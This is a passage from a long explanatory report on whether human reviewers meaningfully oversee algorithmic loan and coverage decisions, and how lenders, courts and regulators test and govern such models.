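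Officers might also improve if they found out when they were wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that studies typically had a single session, no practice and a median of 30 cases. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When people received explanations but didn't learn the correct answers, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people received both explanations and correct answers, the pair did better by 0.3, though plausible values ranged from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.48.

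None of the studies compared feedback with no feedback directly, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference. A lack of feedback could plausibly still explain part of the poor average result, and it is a practical problem for lenders. Berger and colleagues note that feedback helps when it is accurate and prompt, but a loan officer may wait two years to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and she never learns whether someone she declined would have repaid.

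### Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Newer experiments help show why reviewers can like an explanation that does little to improve their judgement.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice with or without an explanation in ordinary language. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

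Overall accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer of the machine's mistakes. If 900 of 1,000 recommendations were correct and people behaved as in the experiment, they would make about 669 right decisions without explanations and 709 with them. The whole gain would come from accepting more of the machine's recommendations, and people would catch slightly fewer mistakes. A manager who saw only the 40 additional correct decisions might wrongly credit better scrutiny.

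Other experiments suggest that the reviewer's experience with AI matters. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, participants with no AI experience switched to its answer 73.3% of the time if they saw text explanations. Experienced participants switched 36.9% of the time with text explanations, but 59.0% with bar charts. So an explanation that works for the lender's data scientists may mislead a newly hired loan officer, and vice versa.

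The content of the explanation matters too. Earlier fact-checking studies found that fluent summaries could persuade people of false conclusions. *Show me the evidence* (2026) instead tested explanations that picked out passages from the evidence and described how each contributed to the AI's verdict or its certainty. People who saw them relied on wrong advice no more than people who saw no explanation. The researchers think pointing to the evidence may make flaws easier to spot, but caution that a system could also mislead people by cherry-picking passages.

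*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, also reports that participants found having explanations more helpful than having none. One said that reading them sometimes exposed "errors in the AI's logic". Participants reported using the explanations in 55.5% of cases where the AI was correct and 48.1% where it was wrong. People can find explanations helpful without catching more errors, so a survey that asked officers only about helpfulness would not show whether they caught more.

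The most encouraging result comes from the review of default judgments, which resembles a loan officer's work. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who did not respond to a lawsuit, and a reviewer has to confirm that the case meets a series of legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), the AI outperformed unassisted people on every requirement, and people with the AI did better than the AI alone on most of them. This differs from the average result in the meta-analysis, where adding people to an AI that outperformed them made decisions worse. Reviewers with the AI accepted some wrong recommendations on questions that unassisted reviewers got right, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its good advice than they lost from its bad advice.

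Breaking the decision into requirements may have helped, because a reviewer can check one requirement against the file more easily than a verdict on the whole case. This is a reason for the lender to give reviewers a list of specific claims, each linked to a line in the bank statements, instead of a recommendation followed by a persuasive paragraph.

### Bankers, recruiters and a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers stop a system from discriminating, using 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

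The researchers first had 528 people act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers against the clock, which stood in for work, and played a game that stood in for a loan, in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. The researchers trained models to predict how well each applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" ones did not. The professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, some unaided, some with a fair model's advice and some with a generic model's. They earned more if they chose applicants who performed well.

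The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, with plus signs next to "male" and minus signs next to "female".

Participants followed the fair and generic systems equally. They slightly favoured women when unaided, showed no gender preference with the fair system, and discriminated against women with the generic one. The fair system did not remove bias by nationality.

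These professionals often rejected the system's recommendations. Even when it graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias. Yet the system's weak influence was enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination across the group. A reviewer can reject a large share of a system's recommendations and still pass on its bias, which is another reason not to trust an override rate.

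The stakes were a few euros and the tasks were sums and a game, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real loans. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They also complained that nobody had told them when to override the system or whether their decisions had turned out well, information that real employers could provide.

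### What to measure instead

To find out whether its officers' review works, the lender has to know the right answer in some cases, or at least what an officer would have decided without the machine. It knows the right answer when it has deliberately planted an error in the machine's recommendation. To learn what an officer would have decided without the machine, it can have a second officer decide the same case without seeing the recommendation or the first officer's decision.

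To plant errors, an analyst takes past applications in which the evidence clearly settles the answer. She makes some of the recommendations wrong, for instance by relabelling a gift as a loan repayment, leaves the others correct, and mixes them all into the officers' normal queue. Officers know that the lender runs such tests but not which cases are tests, and the software ensures that no real applicant receives a letter because of a test.

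The test measures the share of wrong recommendations that officers catch and the share of correct ones they overturn, which the override rate combines into one figure. If officers catch 12 of 40 planted errors, the catch rate is 30%, though with only 40 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. The lender also needs to vary the planted errors. If the analyst keeps planting mislabelled transfers, officers may become good at finding those but remain poor at noticing a missing statement.

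Planted cases also give an officer faster feedback than repayments do, because the analyst can tell her the correct answer the same afternoon.

In a blind second decision, another officer decides the same application without seeing the recommendation or the first officer's decision. Suppose the lender does this with 200 applications, and the blind officers disagree with the machine in 40, while the officers who saw the recommendation departed from it in only eight. The recommendation seems to have influenced many decisions, but not necessarily for the worse, because the machine may have been right in most of the 40. A senior officer should decide those 40 from the evidence, without knowing who or what recommended each outcome.

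The lender also needs to know how often two officers disagree when neither has seen the machine's advice. If they differ on 30 cases in 200, much of the disagreement between officers and the machine is ordinary variation between officers.

A simpler arrangement is to ask every officer for a provisional decision before the software shows its recommendation. Green cites experiments in which prompts like this improved the results of people working with algorithms. Asking first takes longer because the officer must read the file before seeing the recommendation. But the record shows what she thought beforehand and whether the recommendation changed her mind. The lender can then compare the changes that improved her decisions with those that made them worse.

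The lender should give officers the results of whatever it measures. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's findings, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. If managers use the same data to punish officers who depart from the machine's recommendations, they remove one of the conditions that made the review worthwhile.

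### nH Predict

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth depends on whether staff were free to depart from a tool's estimate of how long a patient would need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used the tool, called nH Predict. The case concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide the public health benefits that mainly cover people over 65.

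In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length estimated by the nH Predict tool. The company replied that the tool was a guide for planning care and did not make coverage decisions, which the company said it based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

The report and the reply could both be true. The tool can determine a denial that staff issue if their managers hold them to its estimate. For a patient with an estimate of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each employee's average instead, an employee could keep one patient longer only by ending another's stay early. In either case, she would have formal authority to disagree with the estimate, but disagreeing would count against her.

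The estate of a patient named Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued the same month, alleging that the insurer used the algorithm to withhold care improperly. According to *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026), they argue that this was inconsistent with plan documents under which clinicians would make coverage decisions. The court is therefore considering what the insurer promised its members, not a general rule about AI in medicine.

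So far the judges have ruled on which claims may proceed and what evidence the insurer must hand over. In February 2025 the court let some of the claims go ahead, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. UnitedHealth Group opposed the plaintiffs' demand for documents in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed on 4 February. On 9 March a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce a broad set of records about its AI-driven claims processes, as ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports. According to Law360, these include records on whether the insurer designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement.

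An order to disclose such records does not establish that the tool overrode anyone. The court is still some way from deciding that question. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) extended the plaintiffs' deadline for disclosing their experts to 14 October.

The records could show more about whether the review was real than the job titles of the people who signed the denials. Workload figures would show how long a clinician had for each patient. Appraisals would show whether staff were penalized for exceeding the estimate. Independent doctors could judge a sample of patient files without seeing the estimate, which would show whether the clinicians' decisions followed the patients' needs or the tool.

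### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affects them. Regulators do not accept that a person clicking a button is enough to exempt a decision, although the article read literally would allow it. In guidance that Green quotes, European data protection authorities require oversight to be more than "a token gesture", and the UK's Information Commissioner likewise does not count a reviewer who has merely "rubberstamped" an outcome.

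The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a figure and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court reasoned that counting only the bank's final step would leave a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

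The test therefore depends on how much a score influences outcomes in practice, not on whether a person is involved at the final step. The Court set no percentage for "strongly". At the lender, the applicant who scored 14% received a plainly automated decision. The case of referred applicants is less certain, because *SCHUFA* concerned a score that one company supplied to another, while the lender's own system produces the recommendation its officers see. But if the officers almost never departed from that recommendation, the lender would struggle to argue that they were making the decisions. The lender's results from blind second decisions would be better evidence of the officers' role than their signatures.

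Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For credit scoring, these duties start on 2 December 2027, along with the Act's other high-risk requirements.

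Together, the two articles cover most of the five conditions, but they concentrate on what reviewers are able to do, and the experiments show that reviewers often don't do it even when they can. *Better together*, an academic article on the Act, describes correcting AI bias as one purpose of human oversight. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, discrimination still occurred even though participants knew about the bias, could see it on the screen and were free to reject the advice. Even a lender that has met every design requirement will have to test its oversight to know whether it is effective.

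California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Employers that rely primarily on such systems must provide human review, notice and access to data (CDF Labor Law, *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger*, 2026). The governor approved the act on 30 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 July 2027 (*California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*). Before the governor signed it, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described it as the first such law in the country (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*).

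The law distinguishes relying solely on a system from relying primarily on it. This avoids the weakness that Green found in rules about solely automated decisions, where adding a nominal human step is enough to escape the rules. According to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, when the system is the main basis for a decision, a person must review and corroborate it, and the worker may ask to see the data behind it. Corroborating a finding usually means supporting it with other evidence, so a manager who only rereads the software's report and signs it would have a weak claim to have corroborated it.

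The law could protect the officers who review loan applications, though not the applicants. If a California lender's software flagged an officer for overturning too many recommendations, her manager would have to look at the cases himself before dismissing her mainly on that basis. If he found that she had been right about the bank transfers, the flag would be evidence of a fault in the recommendations.

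## How management supervises the logic as a whole

A loan officer who reviews one application may catch a gift that the software has labelled as a loan repayment, but she can't tell from that file whether the model underestimates the risk of default or whether the 12% cut-off is still sensible. Those faults show up only across thousands of applications, so managers need people who look for them and can get the logic changed. Banks have more practice at this than most organisations, and US bank examiners had guidance on credit scoring models as early as 1997.

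### Effective challenge

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on models, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models. This risk depends on the model's assumptions, complexity and data, on how much business relies on its output, and on its purpose. Even an accurate model can carry a high risk if staff misuse it. Banks should also consider their models together, because several can share a weakness. At the lender, the fraud rules and the default model both use the credit bureau's report, so one error in the report could affect both.

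The word "financial" makes this definition narrow, because it appears to leave out what an applicant loses when the lender wrongly refuses her.

The main safeguard is effective challenge, which means critical analysis of a model by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and the standing to have them fixed. A data scientist whose bonus depends on launching the model lacks independence, and a consultant lacks standing if nobody has to answer the report. In the Robodebt case, government lawyers had the expertise to warn that income averaging might be unlawful, but their warning did not stop the scheme.

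According to the Federal Reserve, the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its risk function. This suits a small lender that can't afford a separate validation department, but it also makes an organisation chart little evidence that anyone is seriously challenging the models. A list of the validators' objections and what management did about each is better evidence. If the validators have asked for no changes in five years, either the models have been unusually good or nobody is challenging them.

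### Conceptual soundness

A validator judges whether a model is conceptually sound by examining its design, its data and its developers' judgements, such as what counts as a default. Suppose the lender's developers counted every loan that fell 90 days behind as a default, while the credit department calculated the loss of 4,400 from loans it had written off. If 30% of borrowers who fall 90 days behind later catch up and earn the lender its usual 600, the average loss on a default as the developers defined it is 0.7 × 4,400 − 0.3 × 600, or 2,900. The break-even point then rises from 12% to about 17%.

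Each team was right by its own definition. A validator assigned to check only the model would probably miss the mismatch, because the fault is in how the model and the cut-off were combined.

When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies accept other evidence, such as interpretability measures or a comparison with another model. The comparison is probably safer, because explanation methods often give conflicting results. The lender could run a readable scorecard on the same applications and have someone investigate the cases where the two models differ most.

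### Comparing predictions with repayments

Outcomes analysis compares what a model predicted with what happened. Suppose the lender looks back at 5,000 loans it approved two years ago. The model gave them an average default probability of 4%, so the lender expected 200 defaults, but 300 borrowers defaulted. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation of their number is √(5,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 13.9. The 100 extra defaults are then about 7.2 standard deviations, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

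But a recession or a factory closure affects many borrowers at once, so defaults are not fully independent. If the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults is *r*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + 4,999 × *r*.

| Correlation between any two borrowers | Standard deviation | Size of the 100 extra defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 7.2 standard deviations |
| 0.001 | 33.9 | 2.9 standard deviations |
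| 0.01 | 98.9 | 1.0 standard deviation |

Even a correlation as small as 0.01 makes an almost impossible result ordinary. The test can therefore rule out a series of unrelated losses, but not a bad year. In either case, the lender needs to know why it made 1.5 million on these loans instead of the 2 million it expected.

Dividing the loans by score helps. Here are two ways in which the same 300 defaults could have arisen:

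| Score | Loans | Expected defaults | Defaults, pattern A | Defaults, pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 2,000 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 3% to 5% | 2,000 | 80 | 120 | 80 |
| 5% to 12%, approved by an officer | 1,000 | 80 | 120 | 180 |
| Total | 5,000 | 200 | 300 | 300 |

In pattern A, defaults are 50% higher than predicted in every band. The model still ranks borrowers correctly but its estimates are too low, as might happen in a recession. If this continued, a score of 8% would mean a true risk of 12%, and the lender should stop approving loans that score above 8%. In pattern B, automatic approvals perform exactly as the model predicted, and all the extra defaults come from referred applications. The default model may be wrong about riskier borrowers, but the cause could equally be the language model's summaries or the officers' decisions, so retraining the default model might not help.

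The lender should decide in advance how large a gap it will act on. The Federal Reserve suggests that a bank adjust its model, recalibrate it or build a new one when deviations persist beyond the bank's thresholds. Recalibration keeps the ranking and corrects the probabilities, which would suit pattern A. A bank can also apply an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output, while it looks for the cause.

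Defaults take a long time to appear, so the lender also has to monitor what it can see sooner. Credit analysts often use the population stability index, which measures how far the mix of cases has moved:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose a lender used to approve 50% of applications automatically, refer 20% and decline 30%, and the shares are now 44%, 20% and 36%. The index is (−0.06) × ln(0.88) + 0.06 × ln(1.2), or about 0.02. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 counts as stable. Yet with 50,000 applications a year, the lender now declines 3,000 more applications annually. An index that is useful for maintaining the model can miss a change that matters to applicants, so the lender should also report the number of refusals.

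### Applicants the lender turned away

None of these tests shows whether the lender was right to decline applicants, because the lender has no repayments from them to compare with their scores. The model can stay wrong about declined applicants while its results on approved loans look perfect. Retraining doesn't necessarily help, because the new training data come from people the old model approved.

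Approved loans can give clues about whether the model is too harsh on applicants above the cut-off. Suppose the model overestimates the risk of lending to seasonal workers because their incomes vary from month to month. The lender has approved 200 of them with an average predicted default risk of 8%, so it expects 16 defaults, but only six occur, about 2.6 standard deviations below the prediction. Officers may have picked the safest seasonal workers, so the analyst should compare them with other applicants whom officers approved at similar scores. If the difference remains, the model is probably too harsh on seasonal workers above the cut-off too, though this assumes that the pattern continues there.

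A random sample of loans to people above the cut-off would be better evidence. Suppose the lender made 400 loans to applicants who scored 14%. If the model is right, these loans would lose 40,000 in total. The default rate in the sample would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 14% from 10% but not from 12%. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take nearly 1,200 loans and cost about 116,000. About 56 of the 400 borrowers would default and damage their credit records, so the lender should start with small loans and check that each applicant can afford the repayments.

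A cheaper method is to buy credit bureau data on declined applicants who borrowed elsewhere. But the other lender may have approved them because it knew something reassuring about them, and its loans may have had different terms.

### What SR 26-2 covers

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and deterministic rules with no such theory behind their design or use. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly. Much of the lender's decision therefore falls outside the guidance.

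| Part of the decision | Is it a model under SR 26-2? |
|---|---|
| Eligibility and fraud rules | No, unless a statistical, economic or financial theory underpins them |
| Default model | Yes |
| 12% cut-off | Arguable. The sum is simple arithmetic, but it applies an economic argument to a model's output |
| Language model's summary and recommendation | No |
| Loan officer's judgement | No |

Robodebt's averaging would probably have counted as simple arithmetic. The agencies do expect a bank's ordinary risk management to guide its controls over anything the guidance leaves out, but they don't describe those controls.

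SR 26-2 also sets no enforceable standards, and non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk, such as unsafe lending caused by weak validation. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too. For a lender the size of the hypothetical one, it is mainly a source of good practice.

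In April the agencies planned to ask banks and others about model risk and the use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said this request for information would come "in the near future", but it does not appear to have come out by the end of November. The FDIC has published a different request that mentions agentic AI, about how it examines banks' information technology (FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*).

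By October US regulators were already asking banks how they limit and audit AI agents and would shut them down, according to sources cited in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

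The OCC's framework fills part of the gap, but it creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It is most useful to banks for anticipating examiners' questions.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada has chosen a wider scope. *Guideline E-23*, the model-risk guideline from its financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), applies to banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies. It covers all their models, whatever the source or purpose, according to Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025). OSFI published the final version on 11 September 2025, as Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use* reports. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027.

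During the consultation on OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, some firms objected that the definition of a model was too broad. OSFI replied in the letter that accompanies the guideline that it had left the definition "intentionally broad". A Canadian bank would therefore be unwise to assume that its language model is exempt.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued its principles in 2023. They apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to reduce the remaining risk. The PRA wrote them to be technology-neutral and planned refinements for 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

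The PRA also treats fixed rules differently from the US agencies. It asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts of their model-risk framework to complex rules that have a material effect on business decisions, even if the rules don't count as models. This is the better approach for the lender because its eligibility rules and cut-offs determine who gets a loan as much as its default model does, and an error in them can last as long.

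### Models from outside suppliers

Suppliers often refuse to reveal a model's code, data or method. Under SR 26-2, the bank should still try to understand how the supplier designed and tested the model, and should compare the model's predictions with outcomes. If the bank adapts the product, it should document and justify the changes. On 11 September 2026, US regulators also asked for comments on proposed guidance about suppliers in general (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

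Countries differ on what to do when a supplier won't explain enough about its model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Japan's regulator accepts validation based on the best available information, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a bought model as unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it. Few firms could use a commercial language model under a strict reading of the Emirati rule. Under the Japanese approach, a supplier can make validation easier to pass by revealing less, unless the bank is willing to reject the product.

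For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms and found that 75% used AI. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of those users said they had only a "partial understanding" of it, and that outside suppliers provided a third of all uses, up from 17% in 2022.

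These answers are the firms' own assessments. "Partial understanding" could describe a bank that has tested a supplier's model thoroughly but doesn't know its training data, or one that has read only the supplier's marketing material. A firm that claimed to understand a supplier's language model completely might be more worrying than either. The figures are also two years old. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) reports that a new survey closed to responses on 31 July 2026.

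The lender can test a supplier's model without seeing inside it by running past applications through it, comparing the scores with repayments, and changing one input at a time. But it can't test changes that the supplier doesn't disclose. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* warns that existing suppliers may add AI features or alter their models while the old contract stays in force. The contract should therefore require notice of changes and let the lender keep the earlier version while it tests the new one.

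### Which changes reopen approval

A lender can't seek new approval for every spelling correction, so it needs rules about which changes require approval. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that guidelines often require a process for changing models but don't make clear what counts as a change to an AI model. Some models update themselves as new data arrive, so a single approval date means little for them.

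The lender might sort changes by their possible effect on decisions:

| Change | What the lender does |
|---|---|
| Corrects a spelling mistake in a letter | Logs the change |
| Moves the default model to a new server | Replays stored cases and continues if every score matches |
| Retrains the default model with the same inputs | Has the validator repeat the outcomes tests and examine the decisions that would differ |
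| Adds an input or a new data supplier | Reopens approval of the model |
| Moves a cut-off | Gets approval from the owner of the cut-off |
| Changes the prompt or the language model's version | Runs the fixed test cases and reopens approval if recommendations change more than usual |
| Uses an existing output for a new purpose | Reopens approval, even if the software is the same |

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Moving the cut-off from 12% to 11% changes one digit but could change the outcome for hundreds of people a year.

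Small changes can also add up. Suppose an update needs approval only if it alters more than 2% of outcomes, and the lender makes ten updates that each alter 1%. None needs approval, but up to 10% of outcomes may now differ from those of the system management approved. The lender should therefore compare each new version with the last approved version as well as the one it replaces.

Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes how a bank may document a system's permitted use before deployment and again after a material change, preferably in testable terms. A one-time approval may not be enough for language models and agents, because prompts, updates and suppliers can change how they behave (Steptoe, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking*, 2026).

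### Checking that the system still does the same job

Change control depends on someone noticing a change. The team leader who sorted referred applications by the language model's recommendation altered no software, so he would have had nothing to submit. Erpenbach recommends a functional continuity review, which looks for such cases by checking whether a system still does the job management approved.

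The reviewer starts with the approved purpose in the inventory and then finds out how staff use the language model's output. She could sit with officers for a morning, ask them when they look at the recommendation, and find out who else receives it. She could then check the records for effects that the approved purpose can't explain.

Suppose the model recommends declining 40% of referred applications, but of the 400 that lapsed before an officer read them, 360 (90%) had a recommendation to decline. If reading order were unrelated to the recommendation, we would expect about 160. The reviewer therefore has good reason to ask how the team orders its queue.

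Mayer Brown reports that, under the OCC's framework, examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. The team leader was trying to clear a backlog, but nobody had tested whether the recommendations were good enough to decide who got read, and a reasonable result in one week is poor evidence that they were.

The lender could hold a review every year and after events that tend to change how people work, such as staff cuts, a new data source or a sudden rise in applications. Someone outside the team should carry it out, because people who depend on a tool may no longer notice how much they depend on it.

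### When nobody can fully explain the model

Under most guidelines, a model that is hard to explain and important to customers gets a high risk rating and must meet stricter requirements, including on explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it ironic that explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it. They propose a way to keep using some of these models, though their proposals are their own views and not rules.

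They would first scale the requirements to the risk, so that a model that sorts internal emails needs less explanation than one that refuses loans. A firm might also have to justify choosing a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. If it is clearly and significantly better but still falls somewhat short of the standard for explanation, supervisors could grant a waiver with conditions:

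- frequent tests of whether the model's outputs are stable and repeatable, some of them by outside parties
- continuous monitoring, with stronger data governance and human oversight
- circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly if serious faults emerge

One proposal is to allow banks to use their own models to calculate required capital only for certain types of exposure, or to set a stricter output floor. Under the international Basel III rules, a bank's risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its required capital, can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives 100 million and the bank's own models give 50 million, the bank has to use 72.5 million. With a stricter floor of, say, 85%, it would have to use 85 million. The floor limits how far a mistaken model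 can reduce the bank's required capital, even if nobody knows why the model produced 50 million.

Most of the other safeguards also limit harm without helping management explain decisions. Suppose the lender receives 200 applications on a working day and declines about 60, and its circuit breaker stops automatic refusals if there are more than 80 in a day. The breaker would trip within a day if a broken data feed recorded every income as zero, but not if an error wrongly declined four seasonal workers a day, or 1,000 people a year. Stability testing can also miss errors, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, as Robodebt's averaging did.

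To withdraw a model quickly, the lender also needs something to replace it. Having officers read all 200 applications a day, at 20 minutes each, would take about 67 hours a day, or about 11 officers spending six hours each. The lender would do better to keep a tested scorecard ready. Without a fallback, managers will be reluctant to stop the model even when the evidence shows they should.

The safeguards can partly replace an explanation, since a long record of accurate predictions may justify a board's reliance on a model it can't follow. But the record doesn't help an engineer find the fault after a circuit breaker trips, or help an applicant learn what to correct. A bank supervisor's waiver would not remove the applicant's legal right to reasons either. For decisions about individuals, these safeguards therefore supplement explanation. They come closer to replacing it where the model mainly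 affects the bank's own money.

### What directors answer for

Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, which include many of the largest in the United States, have a legal duty of oversight. It is known as the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 decision, and the Delaware Supreme Court settled its terms in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can be liable if they utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. In both cases a shareholder has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their duty and were not merely careless.

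Few claims meet this standard, but the one in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) survived a motion to dismiss. The case concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Food safety was central to the company's legal compliance, but the complaint alleged that the board had no committee for it and no regular process for hearing about it. In 2023 a Delaware court held that corporate officers also owe a duty of oversight, within their own areas of responsibility.

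The doctrine would treat the lender's possible failures very differently:

| What the board did | Likely position under *Caremark* |
|---|---|
| Approved a 12% cut-off that loses profitable business | A business judgement, which courts rarely treat as a failure of oversight |
| Read the validator's reports but misunderstood them | Probably no liability without bad faith |
| Made no effort to learn whether loan decisions complied with discrimination law | A possible claim, because that law is central to lending |
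| Knew from repeated warnings that refusals were unlawful and chose to do nothing | A much stronger claim |

Shareholders normally bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, and the declined applicant can't use *Caremark* to recover her loss. The duty therefore falls well short of what Erpenbach means by answering for a decision, and a board could meet it without asking why the cut-off is 12%. To supervise the logic well, boards need a higher standard than the one that keeps directors from being personally liable.

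### What suppliers answer for

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, tests whether a software supplier can be liable for decisions its customers make with its product. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied without success for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's recruitment software. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

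Workday argued that it was not Mobley's employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to proceed on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She contrasted this with software that only applies an employer's own criteria. Mobley said one rejection had arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had made the decision.

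In May 2025 she let the age-discrimination claim go forward as a nationwide collective action open to applicants aged 40 and over. At that stage the court had to decide only whether the allegations were sufficient and whether the applicants' situations were similar enough for them to proceed together, so neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

The agency theory depends on the wording of employment statutes, so it doesn't automatically apply to lending, but its distinction is useful for the hypothetical lender. The supplier of a spreadsheet in which the credit department calculates its cut-off has little influence on who gets a loan, whereas a supplier whose agent labels an applicant's bank transfers makes judgements that can push the applicant over a limit. Even if such a supplier became liable, the lender would still be liable too. National Law Review notes that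 the OCC's framework addresses who is responsible under the contract for a model's errors and for harm to customers. A contract can settle which company pays the other, but it can't remove the applicant's claim against the lender.

### Blaming the nearest employee

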